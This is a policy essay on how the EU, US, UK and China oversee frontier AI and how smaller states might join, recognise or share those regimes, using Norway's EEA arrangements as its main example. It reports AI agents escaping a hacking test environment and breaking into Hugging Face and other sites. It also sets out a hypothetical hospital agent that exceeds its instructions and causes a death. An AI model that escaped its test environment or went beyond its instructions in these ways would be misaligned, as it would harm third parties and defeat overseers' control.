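# Sharing the oversight of frontier AI between major blocs: joining a regime, recognising each other's rules, or keeping a common minimum

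## What overseeing frontier AI involves, and who does it now

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model can draft a contract, write software and search a bank's network for weaknesses, so no existing industry regulator covers everything it can do. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes frontier development as apparently concentrated in a few firms, most of them American. Because the users live nearly everywhere, a government may have to answer to its citizens for the safety of a product that no domestic firm makes and none of its officials has examined.

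Oversight of frontier AI is the public work of making rules for these models, obtaining information about them, testing them, handling incidents and enforcing the rules. The EU, the United States and China are the three most influential blocs in that work. A bloc here means a state or group of states large enough that others must take its AI rules into account. Other countries have to decide what to do alone, what to borrow from a bloc and what to pool with others.

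### Five functions

Rule-making sets out what a developer must do, such as which risks it must assess and at what level of capability that duty begins. Information covers what a government needs to learn from the developer, from the fact that a new model is in training to the results of the company's own safety tests. In testing, officials or independent experts examine the model themselves. Incident handling means receiving reports when something goes wrong, warning others who may be exposed, and making sure the developer fixes the fault. Enforcement means compelling a developer to comply, by fining it or taking the model off the market.

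A government can share any of these functions without sharing the rest. It might copy another country's rules but enforce them in its own courts, or keep its own rules and accept another country's test results. Two governments with no rules in common could still warn each other about a dangerous model. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can imagine such warnings going even to China if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, according to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

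Scholars who design new international bodies divide the work in much the same way. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals, sorts them into seven models by function, including bodies that coordinate regulation, enforce standards or respond to emergencies. There are more than five models partly because the review includes joint research and the distribution of AI's benefits, which are not oversight. The review does not settle whether one body should have several functions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does under its dual mandate.

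The functions depend on one another. Officials cannot enforce a duty to manage risk unless they can find out whether the developer has managed it, and the results of a test that finds a dangerous capability are only advisory unless a rule obliges someone to act on them. Enforcement is probably the hardest function to hand over, because a fine or a sales ban requires a court and jurisdiction over a territory.

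### Why one government's oversight may not suffice

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, about 700 AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face is an American company, but developers across Europe depend on it, and a European Commission official treated the break-in as an effect on the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The article also lists European and Australian websites among the targets of escaped agents from several developers.

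The European Commission already had a legal right to reports of serious incidents, and it received some. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had learned of certain cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November her officials sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe.

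This is decent evidence that one government's information and incident handling can fall short when the developer, the test and the victims are in different jurisdictions. It is weaker evidence for common rules. Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and governments cannot get information that the developer itself lacks by exchanging reports. A stricter European statute would not have put a European inspector at the test either, because, according to the official, the Commission's rules begin to apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

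### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's nearest term for frontier models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models at a given time, plus any with an equivalent impact.

"Most advanced" is a hard standard to administer, so the legislators added a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest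 the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it may change the threshold. It will probably need to, because as computing gets cheaper, more models will cross a fixed threshold, including some well behind the frontier.

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55* sets out four further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

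- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks covered include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model that poses such risks.

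The duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes them in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

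The duties applied to providers from 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Both apply wherever the provider has its headquarters. Between those dates, the EU amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in hiring or medical devices, to late 2027 and 2028, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

The European Commission can now demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and anything else the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluation. Before appointing an expert,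 the Commission must consider that person's ties to the provider, including contracts over at least the previous twelve months.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. The article also covers requests to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding of infringement and there is a risk of serious damage.

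*Article 101* allows fines for a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The company may respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

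The AI Office has started with its milder measures. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In late November it was still gathering answers about the summer's incidents. An open letter from three civil-society groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for the full range of enforcement, including evaluations, fines and market removal. The signatories also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They have an interest in stricter enforcement, but the law supports this objection. Article 55 leaves the evaluation and the risk assessment to the developer, and an official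 check happens only if the Commission decides to make one.

### The United States

US federal oversight relies on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the director of the National Security Agency designates models above a certain threshold as "covered frontier models". The American and European definitions are both meant to cover the most capable models, but the American one depends only on cyberattack capability and the European presumption on the amount of computation, so a model could meet one without meeting the other.

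Participation is voluntary for developers. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*, developers who take part share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the same period as time for the government to assess a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House called off signing a nearly identical draft in late May after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

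The order also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury, through which government and industry coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. This is a kind of incident handling, though it covers flaws in software that AI might attack, not failures of the AI itself.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is responsible for civilian testing. It examines frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI cannot order a company to submit a model or to withhold one from release.

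In the US, binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is uncertain how long these laws will stand. The White House has issued orders aimed at halting state regulation of AI, and CERRE considers the tension between the states and Washington unresolved.

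On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no agency can enforce it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain is outside the AI Act and has no statute on frontier models. Its government body AISI tests models but does not regulate them. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to give AISI access to models before release, and it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess its safety. Within a week, AISI published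 a warning about the model's ability to break into critical infrastructure.

Testing without legal power can still change a product. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The article is favourable to AISI and was written by a Google-sponsored policy fellow, and Google DeepMind is one of the companies AISI tests. Even so, the article says that AISI cannot impose a decision on a company or a government. AISI has access only as long as developers think it is worth granting.

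### China

China's rules apply to a developer mainly when it offers a service to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the output, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter. Officials can ask about training data and algorithms during an inspection. The Measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal use of a powerful model.

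CERRE describes Chinese AI firms as private but effectively subordinate to state objectives, so officials may have less need for written powers. This also makes it harder for a foreign government to compare the Chinese regime with its own, because the Measures set out only some of what a developer in China has to do.

The table compares the four regimes as they stand at the end of 2026.

| | EU | United States | United Kingdom | China |
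|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-making** | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Federal executive order; state laws in California and New York | No rules specific to frontier models | Interim Measures of 2023 |
| **Information** | Duty to notify, document and answer requests | Voluntary at federal level; duty to publish safety frameworks under state law | By agreement with developers | Algorithm filing; answers during inspections |
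| **Testing** | By the developer; the Commission may run its own | CAISI and a classified cyber benchmark | AISI, often before release | Security assessment for some public services |
| **Incident handling** | Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office | Federal clearinghouse for software flaws; incident reports to states | No duty specific to frontier models | Duty to stop, correct and report illegal content |
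| **Enforcement** | Fines, restriction, withdrawal, recall | Civil penalties under state law only | None | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws; suspension of service |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Voluntary (federal); binding (state) | Voluntary | Binding |
| **Trigger** | Link to the EU market, with heavier duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Classified cyber threshold (federal); 10^26 FLOP (California) | Developer's consent | Service to the public in mainland China |

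### Three ways to share the work

European countries outside the EU have long had to decide how closely to tie their rules to the EU's, and their arrangements provide convenient names for the options for AI. The comparisons apply only partly, because most of those arrangements are about market access, the legal right to offer a product or service to customers in a jurisdiction.

**Joining a bloc's regime** means accepting its rules, and later changes to them, without a vote. Norway does this with EU market law through the European Economic Area (EEA), the agreement that extends the single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. An EU act binds Norway only after a joint committee has added it to the agreement. The Commission marked its July 2026 regulation on model evaluations as a text with EEA relevance, which makes it a candidate for addition. Norway is only a loose comparison, because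 it accepts rules across a whole economy and gets access to a whole market in return. A country that joined for frontier AI alone would accept far fewer rules and get far less in return. Its companies can already sell models in the EU by complying with the Act, so the benefit would have to be something else, perhaps a share of the AI Office's information and test results.

**Recognising each other's rules** keeps two separate regimes and connects them by agreement. In mutual recognition, each side accepts specified tests, certificates or rules of the other. In an equivalence decision (called adequacy in data protection), one side decides for itself that the other's rules achieve the same result, and it can revoke that decision. Some agreements add dynamic alignment, a duty to keep one's rules in step as the other side's change. Switzerland, which deals with the EU through a set of sectoral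 agreements, is the usual example. For many industrial products, each side accepts the other's certificates of conformity. Much of that recognition works because Switzerland has written its product rules to match the EU's, so the two regimes are not equals, and Switzerland's position is closer to Norway's than the term "mutual recognition" suggests. Frontier AI also lacks an established certificate that one authority could issue and another accept.

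**Keeping a common minimum** places the fewest obligations on participants. They accept a small set of duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and each decides for itself what to require above that. The comparable position in trade is that of a country that trades with the EU on World Trade Organization (WTO) terms alone. It writes its own product rules, and its exporters meet the EU's rules when they sell there. The comparison with trade is weakest here because WTO law mainly restrains regulation. A member may not discriminate against foreign goods or make its technical rules more restrictive of trade than a legitimate aim requires. WTO law does not oblige members to make any product safe, whereas a common minimum for frontier AI would have to bind every participant to minimum safety duties.

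## The case for joining a larger bloc's regime without a vote

Supporters of rule-taking (joining a bloc's regime without a vote) argue that a small state is safer with strong rules it did not vote on than with rules of its own that it cannot enforce. Norway, for example, has about 5.6 million inhabitants and no company that builds frontier models. If it wrote its own law on these models, its officials would have to check the safety work of some of the world's richest companies, and a developer that disliked the law could leave the Norwegian market at little cost. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants and can back its rules with heavy fines.

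### What a small state hopes to gain

Under a shared rulebook, a developer prepares one set of documents for the whole area, and a Norwegian firm that builds on a frontier model can expect the same technical information as its Swedish competitor. In a memo of December 2024, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, Norway's digital ministry gives priority to implementing the AI Act quickly, so that Norwegian rules stay in step with those of EU countries and Norway keeps its place in the European digital market. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, also welcomed the plan to bring the Act in quickly. The technology industry's association, TEK Norge, supports the aims of the bill in its *Høringssvar*.

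Expertise is probably the best argument for joining a regime for frontier models. The ministry expects that whichever authority becomes Norway's AI supervisor will need extra resources just to enforce the parts of the Act left to national authorities. Evaluating a frontier model takes rarer skills. The AI Office can hire people with those skills and appoint outside experts, so a country inside the regime would not have to assemble its own team.

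The third benefit is market access. The Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* presents the EEA as a bargain in which Norwegian companies compete in the single market on the same terms as EU companies, as long as Norway keeps adding the EU laws that affect that market. The three countries also contribute EUR 3.268 billion for 2021–2028 to 15 EU member states, according to the EEA Council's *Progress Report by the EEA Joint Committee* (2026).

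A country can follow every rule and still lose some of that access. In November 2025 the European Commission restricted imports of ferro-alloys, metals used in making steel, including those from its EEA partners. Iceland's foreign minister protested that her country's producers followed the same rules as their EU competitors, according to minutes from the EEA Council (2026). She also said that the Commission had never before used the agreement's safeguard clause to suspend that access. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis replied that the agreement permits safeguards, and that the three countries belong to the internal market but not to the EU's common trade policy. One such case since 1994 is a good record for market access.

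### How an EU law becomes binding in Norway

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser. It became part of the EEA Agreement in 2026, so it can illustrate the whole procedure.

An EU law can enter the agreement only if it concerns something the agreement covers. The Commission usually marks such a law as a "text with EEA relevance", and experts from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein then assess its relevance themselves. According to the ministry's memo, the Commission left the mark off its original proposal for the AI Act, and the EU's member governments added it in December 2022. A Norwegian working group agreed in 2023 that the Act was relevant, except for matters outside the EEA such as policing and border control.

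The EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU and the three countries sit, then decides by consensus whether to add the law. The three countries must take a single position, so an objection from Liechtenstein can delay the law in Norway. The committee can attach an adaptation text, which changes details such as deadlines, territorial scope or the institution that exercises a power. If the changes go beyond technical adjustments, the EU's governments must first agree on a common position. CBAM needed that step, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) explains.

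The resulting decision, No 283/2026, creates a single CBAM area covering the EU, Norway and Iceland but not Liechtenstein. SteelOrbis, a steel-industry news service, describes the main adaptations. An importer can bring in 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year before the rules apply, and purchases in all three customs territories count towards that total. A permit from one territory is valid in the others.

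If the committee's decision requires a change in Norwegian law, the Storting, Norway's parliament, must first consent. Article 7 of the EEA Agreement requires a state to adopt an EU regulation as it stands, but lets it choose the form and method of implementing a directive. The CBAM decision entered into force on 18 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*, and the rules apply to importers from 1 January 2027. Norway's tax administration will issue permits and collect fines, and customs officers will check the goods, according to EcoPolitic's *Norway intends to introduce CBAM in 2027*.

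The EU published the regulation in May 2023, so the process took three and a half years even though Norway's government wanted the law. Much of that time passed before the Joint Committee had anything to decide. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme (karbontoll) (CBAM)* dates the start of Norway's public consultation to October 2025.

Once a law is in force, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, rather than the European Commission, checks that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein comply with it. (EFTA, the European Free Trade Association, consists of these three countries and Switzerland, which is outside the EEA.) If the Authority thinks that Norway has applied a law late or wrongly, it sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can then sue Norway in the EFTA Court in Luxembourg. The court's judgment binds Norway, but unlike the EU's Court of Justice, the court cannot fine a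 government that ignores its judgment. Norwegian judges may also ask the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion on what an EEA rule means. Lawyers call this the two-pillar structure, because EU institutions supervise the EU states and EFTA institutions supervise the other three.

A country can also refuse a law. Under Article 102 of the agreement, the Joint Committee then has six months to find a solution, for instance by accepting that the country's existing law is equivalent. If it finds none, the part of the agreement that the new law affects is provisionally suspended after a further six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. The suspension affects all three countries, including any that wanted the law.

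Norway came close to testing this in 2011, when its government announced that it would refuse an EU directive on postal services, but a new government dropped the refusal after the 2013 election. Norway properly transposed the directive only in 2016, six years after the deadline, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*. No refusal has yet ended in a suspension, so nobody knows how broadly the EU would interpret "the affected part".

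### The AI Act is not yet part of the EEA

The Joint Committee has not incorporated the AI Act, so the Act does not yet apply as EEA law in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Norway's government put a draft AI law out for consultation in summer 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026, but had given up that date by August 2026. Karianne Tung, then the digital minister, told the news agency NTB that she hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, but that progress depended on negotiations with the EU over adaptations (Estep, 2026, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*).

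On 30 October the government opened another consultation, on the amendments the EU had made to the Act in July. Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, points out that the consultation itself changes no existing Norwegian rule. But it illustrates how a country that takes a bloc's rules also takes its later changes, including those that delay or weaken protections. Norway is now preparing to adopt the EU's postponement of the rules for high-risk systems before it has adopted the rules themselves.

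Even if the spring bill arrives on time, it will come more than a year and a half after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Norwegian companies whose AI systems are for use in the EU already have to comply with the Act, while people in Norway lack its protection. This is a strong argument for incorporating the Act.

It is still undecided who would supervise a frontier model in Norway. In the EU, the AI Office has exclusive power over general-purpose models, and the ministry concludes in its memo that extending this power to Norway requires an adaptation text. It takes the same view of cases where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, because the Act also moves supervision of the product to EU level, which the ministry regards as a transfer of public authority.

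Norway's obvious candidate is Nkom, the communications authority the government has picked to coordinate AI supervision. But in its comments on the draft law, Nkom expects national supervision to focus on high-risk systems and to cover general-purpose models only indirectly, for example when a company builds a language model into a product.

Financial supervision is a more likely template. When the EU gave new agencies power over banks and markets, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein faced the same difficulty, and ministers agreed on a solution in October 2014. The EU agency prepares a draft, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts the binding decision for any of the three countries. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) still cites that agreement when it adds financial laws. Under the same arrangement for AI, the AI Office would do the technical work and the Surveillance Authority would adopt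 any order to restrict a model in Norway.

Norway's constitution gives a reason to expect something of this kind. It allows the Storting to transfer significant powers only to an international organisation that Norway belongs to or is joining, and only by a three-quarters majority. Norway belongs to EFTA but not to the EU. The Storting held such a vote on financial supervision in 2016. Adopting the AI Office's power to fine a developer or withdraw its model might require another, in which case a little over a quarter of the votes could block it.

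### A serious incident in Oslo

Suppose a hospital in Oslo uses a scheduling agent that a Norwegian firm built on an American frontier model. The agent goes beyond its instructions, gets into the hospital's network and shuts down the emergency department's computers. A patient dies. Under the AI Act, a death that an AI system directly or indirectly causes is a serious incident.

Before incorporation, the hospital calls the police. If the agent has exposed patient records, the hospital must also notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, because EU data protection law already applies in Norway through the EEA. Tung was referring to these technology-neutral rules when she told NTB that the delay did not leave AI unregulated. None of them entitles a Norwegian official to see the developer's safety tests or access the model.

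The AI Act does not require the developer to report the accident to Norway. The developer sells the same model in the EU and must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Act does not specify whether that duty covers an accident whose only victims are outside the EU. A careful developer would probably report it, since the same fault could kill someone in Stockholm. Even then, the AI Office would not have to send the report to Norway. If it ordered the developer to restrict the model, the order would cover only the EU market, and the hospital could be running a model that hospitals in Sweden could no longer buy.

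After incorporation, the developer would have to report the Oslo incident to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to the Norwegian authorities. If the scheduling agent counted as a high-risk system, the Norwegian firm would also have to report to the national supervisor, which would inform the European Commission. The firm's duty follows the EU's postponed timetable, so it would not apply before December 2027. The AI Office could demand the developer's records and examine the model, using the Norwegian death as part of its evidence.

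An order to restrict the model in Norway would still take an extra step under the financial template. The Commission would issue an order for the EU and send a draft to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which would adopt a matching order for Norway. The developer could challenge each order in a different court. A delay of some weeks between the orders may be tolerable when they concern a bank's capital reserves, but even a few days would matter if a model were breaking into hospital networks. The adaptation text would therefore need a deadline or an emergency procedure.

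Incorporation would give Norway a right to information and make a ban apply in its territory, the two things it lacks today. It would not quite put Norway under a single supervisor.

### How late the rules arrive

Euractiv reports that the number of EU laws waiting to enter the EEA Agreement rose from 506 in 2014 to a record 671 in 2026. Official documents give lower figures for recent dates. The EEA Council's 2026 report counts 595 on 8 April, down from 615 the previous October. At the November 2025 meeting, Dombrovskis gave a figure of 638, including 53 from before 2021. In May, MojaNorwegia's *Bruksela traci cierpliwość wobec Norwegii. Padł jasny sygnał* (2026), a Polish-language report that draws on NTB, put the figure at 565.

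| Date | Laws waiting | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 506 | Euractiv |
| 1 October 2025 | 615 | EEA Council, progress report |
| 20 November 2025 | 638 | European Commission, in EEA Council minutes |
| 8 April 2026 | 595 | EEA Council, progress report |
| May 2026 | 565 | MojaNorwegia, relaying NTB |
| September 2026 | 671 | Euractiv |

The counts probably differ in what they include. The progress report includes a law only once its EU compliance date has passed, and for 214 of its 595 laws that date had passed less than six months earlier. The official documents support a backlog of around 600, but not the figure of 671 or the claim of a record high. The official count also fell between October and April, so it has not risen steadily over the last few years.

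Marit Schage Andria, who heads EFTA's internal market division, told Euractiv that EFTA recorded 807 new EU laws in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. The official progress reports do not give this total, but they indicate that the Joint Committee added 588 laws that year. The EEA Council's *Progress report of the EEA Joint Committee* (2025) gives 445 between January and 24 October, and the 2026 report implies another 143 by the end of December. If 807 is right, new laws arrived considerably faster than the committee could add them. Some of the shortfall may not yet appear in the official count, because a law joins it only after its EU compliance date.

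The two sides explain the delay differently. Schage Andria blames volume and complexity, since a single EU law now often covers transport, climate and foreign policy. Nicolas von Lingen, who heads the Commission's unit for the EEA countries, told the same seminar that the agreement does not provide for a built-in delay, and he called the backlog a legal and political matter. Both views have support. The committee added 588 laws in a year, which does not look like obstruction, but a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food was still on its list of unfinished business in May 2026.

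Large and contested laws such as the AI Act matter more here than the average law. CBAM took three and a half years from publication. The Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing, took about as long. The EU adopted it in May 2022, and the Joint Committee added it at the end of 2025. At that pace the AI Act would enter the EEA around the beginning of 2028, though two laws are a weak basis for a forecast.

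Delays would continue after incorporation, because the EU will keep changing the rules. If the Commission raised the compute threshold for models with systemic risk, the change would need its own Joint Committee decision, and until then a model could fall under the heavier duties in Norway but not in Denmark. A lag of a few months would do little harm in food labelling, but developers release new frontier models several times a year, so the same lag could last for a model's whole time at the frontier.

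### Rules without a vote

Norwegians elect no members of the European Parliament, and their ministers have no vote in the Council of the EU, so they cannot remove the legislators who wrote the AI Act. Teige raises this point about workers, who could gain protection against harmful algorithms from rules their country had no vote in adopting. The objection holds even if the rules are good. A parliament that must adopt a regulation as it stands can debate but not amend it, and EU legislators will also write the next revision.

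One reply is that Norway does have influence, but earlier in the process. Under Article 99 of the EEA Agreement, the Commission must seek advice from the three countries' experts when it drafts a law, as it does from experts in EU states. The countries also send joint comments on proposals, and the 2026 progress report lists five since the previous November, including one on the EU's planned space law. They take part in 19 EU agencies, usually with a seat on the board but no vote. An observer's seat on the AI Board, where EU governments coordinate how they apply the Act, would be the natural equivalent.

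Norway has a stronger position in technical standards, because its national standards body is a full member of the European standards organisations and votes in them. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian adviser describes sitting on the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act and leading the group that collects Norwegian input. But these standards cover risk management, quality management and bias, mainly for high-risk systems. For frontier models, the important document so far has been the Code of Practice. When the AI Office consulted on it in 2024, Tung urged Norwegians to respond, according to Digi.no's *Kjøreregler for store KI-modeller*. Companies, independent experts and public authorities could all respond, so Norway's government was one respondent among many.

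A country that joins can also still pass some laws of its own. Norway's parliament banned sexual AI images made without the subject's consent before EU rules on them were in place, and the bill's sponsor said the country could not wait, according to RMF24's *Norwedzy mówią "dość" krzywdzącym treściom AI. Jest nowe prawo*. The Consumer Council wants the government to use an opening in the AI Act to ban remote biometric identification altogether. Both examples concern how people use AI. The Act leaves countries much less freedom over the duties of frontier developers, because it is meant to set the same rules for them across the whole market.

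The right to refuse is the most substantial answer to the lack of a vote, and the hardest to use. It lets Norway veto what becomes law there, a power that an EU government lacks once it loses a majority vote. But a refusal puts three countries' access to part of the market at risk, and Norway has never carried one out.

Supporters can also question how much a vote would be worth. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Norway would have little more than 1% of that population, so its vote would rarely decide an outcome. But small EU states also chair negotiations, trade support on one law for support on another, and elect members of parliament who can draft amendments. A larger country would give up more by accepting rules without a vote, so Norway's experience is weaker evidence for such a country.

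In late August 2026 a majority of Icelandic voters rejected further negotiations on EU membership, which would have been a step towards a vote on EU rules. The next day Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir concluded that most of the country was satisfied with the current situation, Euractiv reports, and Icelandic leaders treated the result as support for the EEA.

That conclusion is open to dispute, because the referendum was about membership talks. Membership would have brought Iceland into the EU's common fisheries policy, which the EEA leaves out, so a voter could say no to protect the fishing grounds and still resent every EU law Iceland has to adopt. Someone who wanted to leave the EEA would also have voted no. The result does show that a majority did not think gaining a vote in the EU was reason enough to pursue membership. This counts against the claim that people who live under rule-taking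 find it intolerable, at least when membership is the alternative. It does not show how Icelanders would choose between the EEA and a looser arrangement with fewer EU laws and less access to the market.

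## The case for two regimes recognising each other's rules

The EEA suits countries whose parliaments will adopt laws they cannot amend. The US Congress would be unlikely to accept European law on those terms, and the EU would not accept American law that way. Two governments in that position can still accept some of each other's regulatory work. Each keeps its own legislature and courts, and a developer that has proved something to one regulator does not have to prove it again to the other.

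Mutual recognition saves regulators' time as well as companies' money. An official who repeats a sound evaluation from abroad has less time for models that nobody has examined. Having two regimes also offers some protection against error. A mistake in a single shared rulebook applies everywhere until it is corrected, whereas a second regulator with its own powers can refuse a product that the first has approved.

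These two advantages conflict to some extent. The more a regulator relies on foreign tests, the less likely it is to notice the foreign regulator's mistakes.

### Accepting another country's tests and certificates

Two governments first agree which products and tests the arrangement covers. Each then examines the training, independence and procedures of the other's inspectors or testing laboratories. Once satisfied, it puts them on a list and accepts their reports. A joint committee of officials keeps the list up to date. Either government can stop recognising a single body, or end the whole agreement by giving notice.

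Agreements differ in whose rules the foreign body applies. In the more modest kind, an American laboratory tests a product against EU rules, so the manufacturer can test at home but still has to meet two sets of requirements. In the more ambitious kind, each government accepts products tested against the other's rules because it considers the two sets equivalent.

The EU and the United States have an agreement of the ambitious kind for inspections of medicine factories, which cover such things as hygiene, record-keeping and quality control. They signed it in 1998 but never fully implemented it, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). After several pilot projects they tried again. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could inspect factories to a standard equivalent to its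 own. The FDA assessed each member state's inspectorate separately. It had accepted seven of today's members when the revised agreement took effect on 1 November 2017, and it accepted the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the original signing.

Since that day, EU importers have not had to retest batches of human medicines made and tested in the United States. European inspectors no longer repeat FDA inspections, and EMA expects the FDA not to repeat theirs, though each side may still inspect in the other's territory at any time. In October 2025 the EU also began to let national authorities rely, case by case, on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States.

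The FDA could recognise an inspectorate for some products and not others. According to an archived version of the FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*, the agency recognised Malta's inspectors except for sterile medicines, and Slovakia's only for certain active ingredients in medicines taken by mouth. The working arrangement still excludes human vaccines. Under the agreement, American and European authorities also each make the biggest decision for themselves, which is whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell.

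Recognition in aviation goes further because it covers aircraft design. Under an EU–US agreement in force since May 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home territory certifies a new design, and the other authority then validates the certificate. The second authority concentrates on unusual features and differences between the two sets of rules, and accepts much of the rest.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the Boeing 737 MAX in this way in March 2017. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees. Neither authority properly understood the new flight-control software, which could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

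EASA suspended flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on approving the design changes itself and flew its own tests. It let the aircraft return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did, with some extra conditions. The agreement stayed in force, and EASA now looks more closely at the safety-critical parts of American designs.

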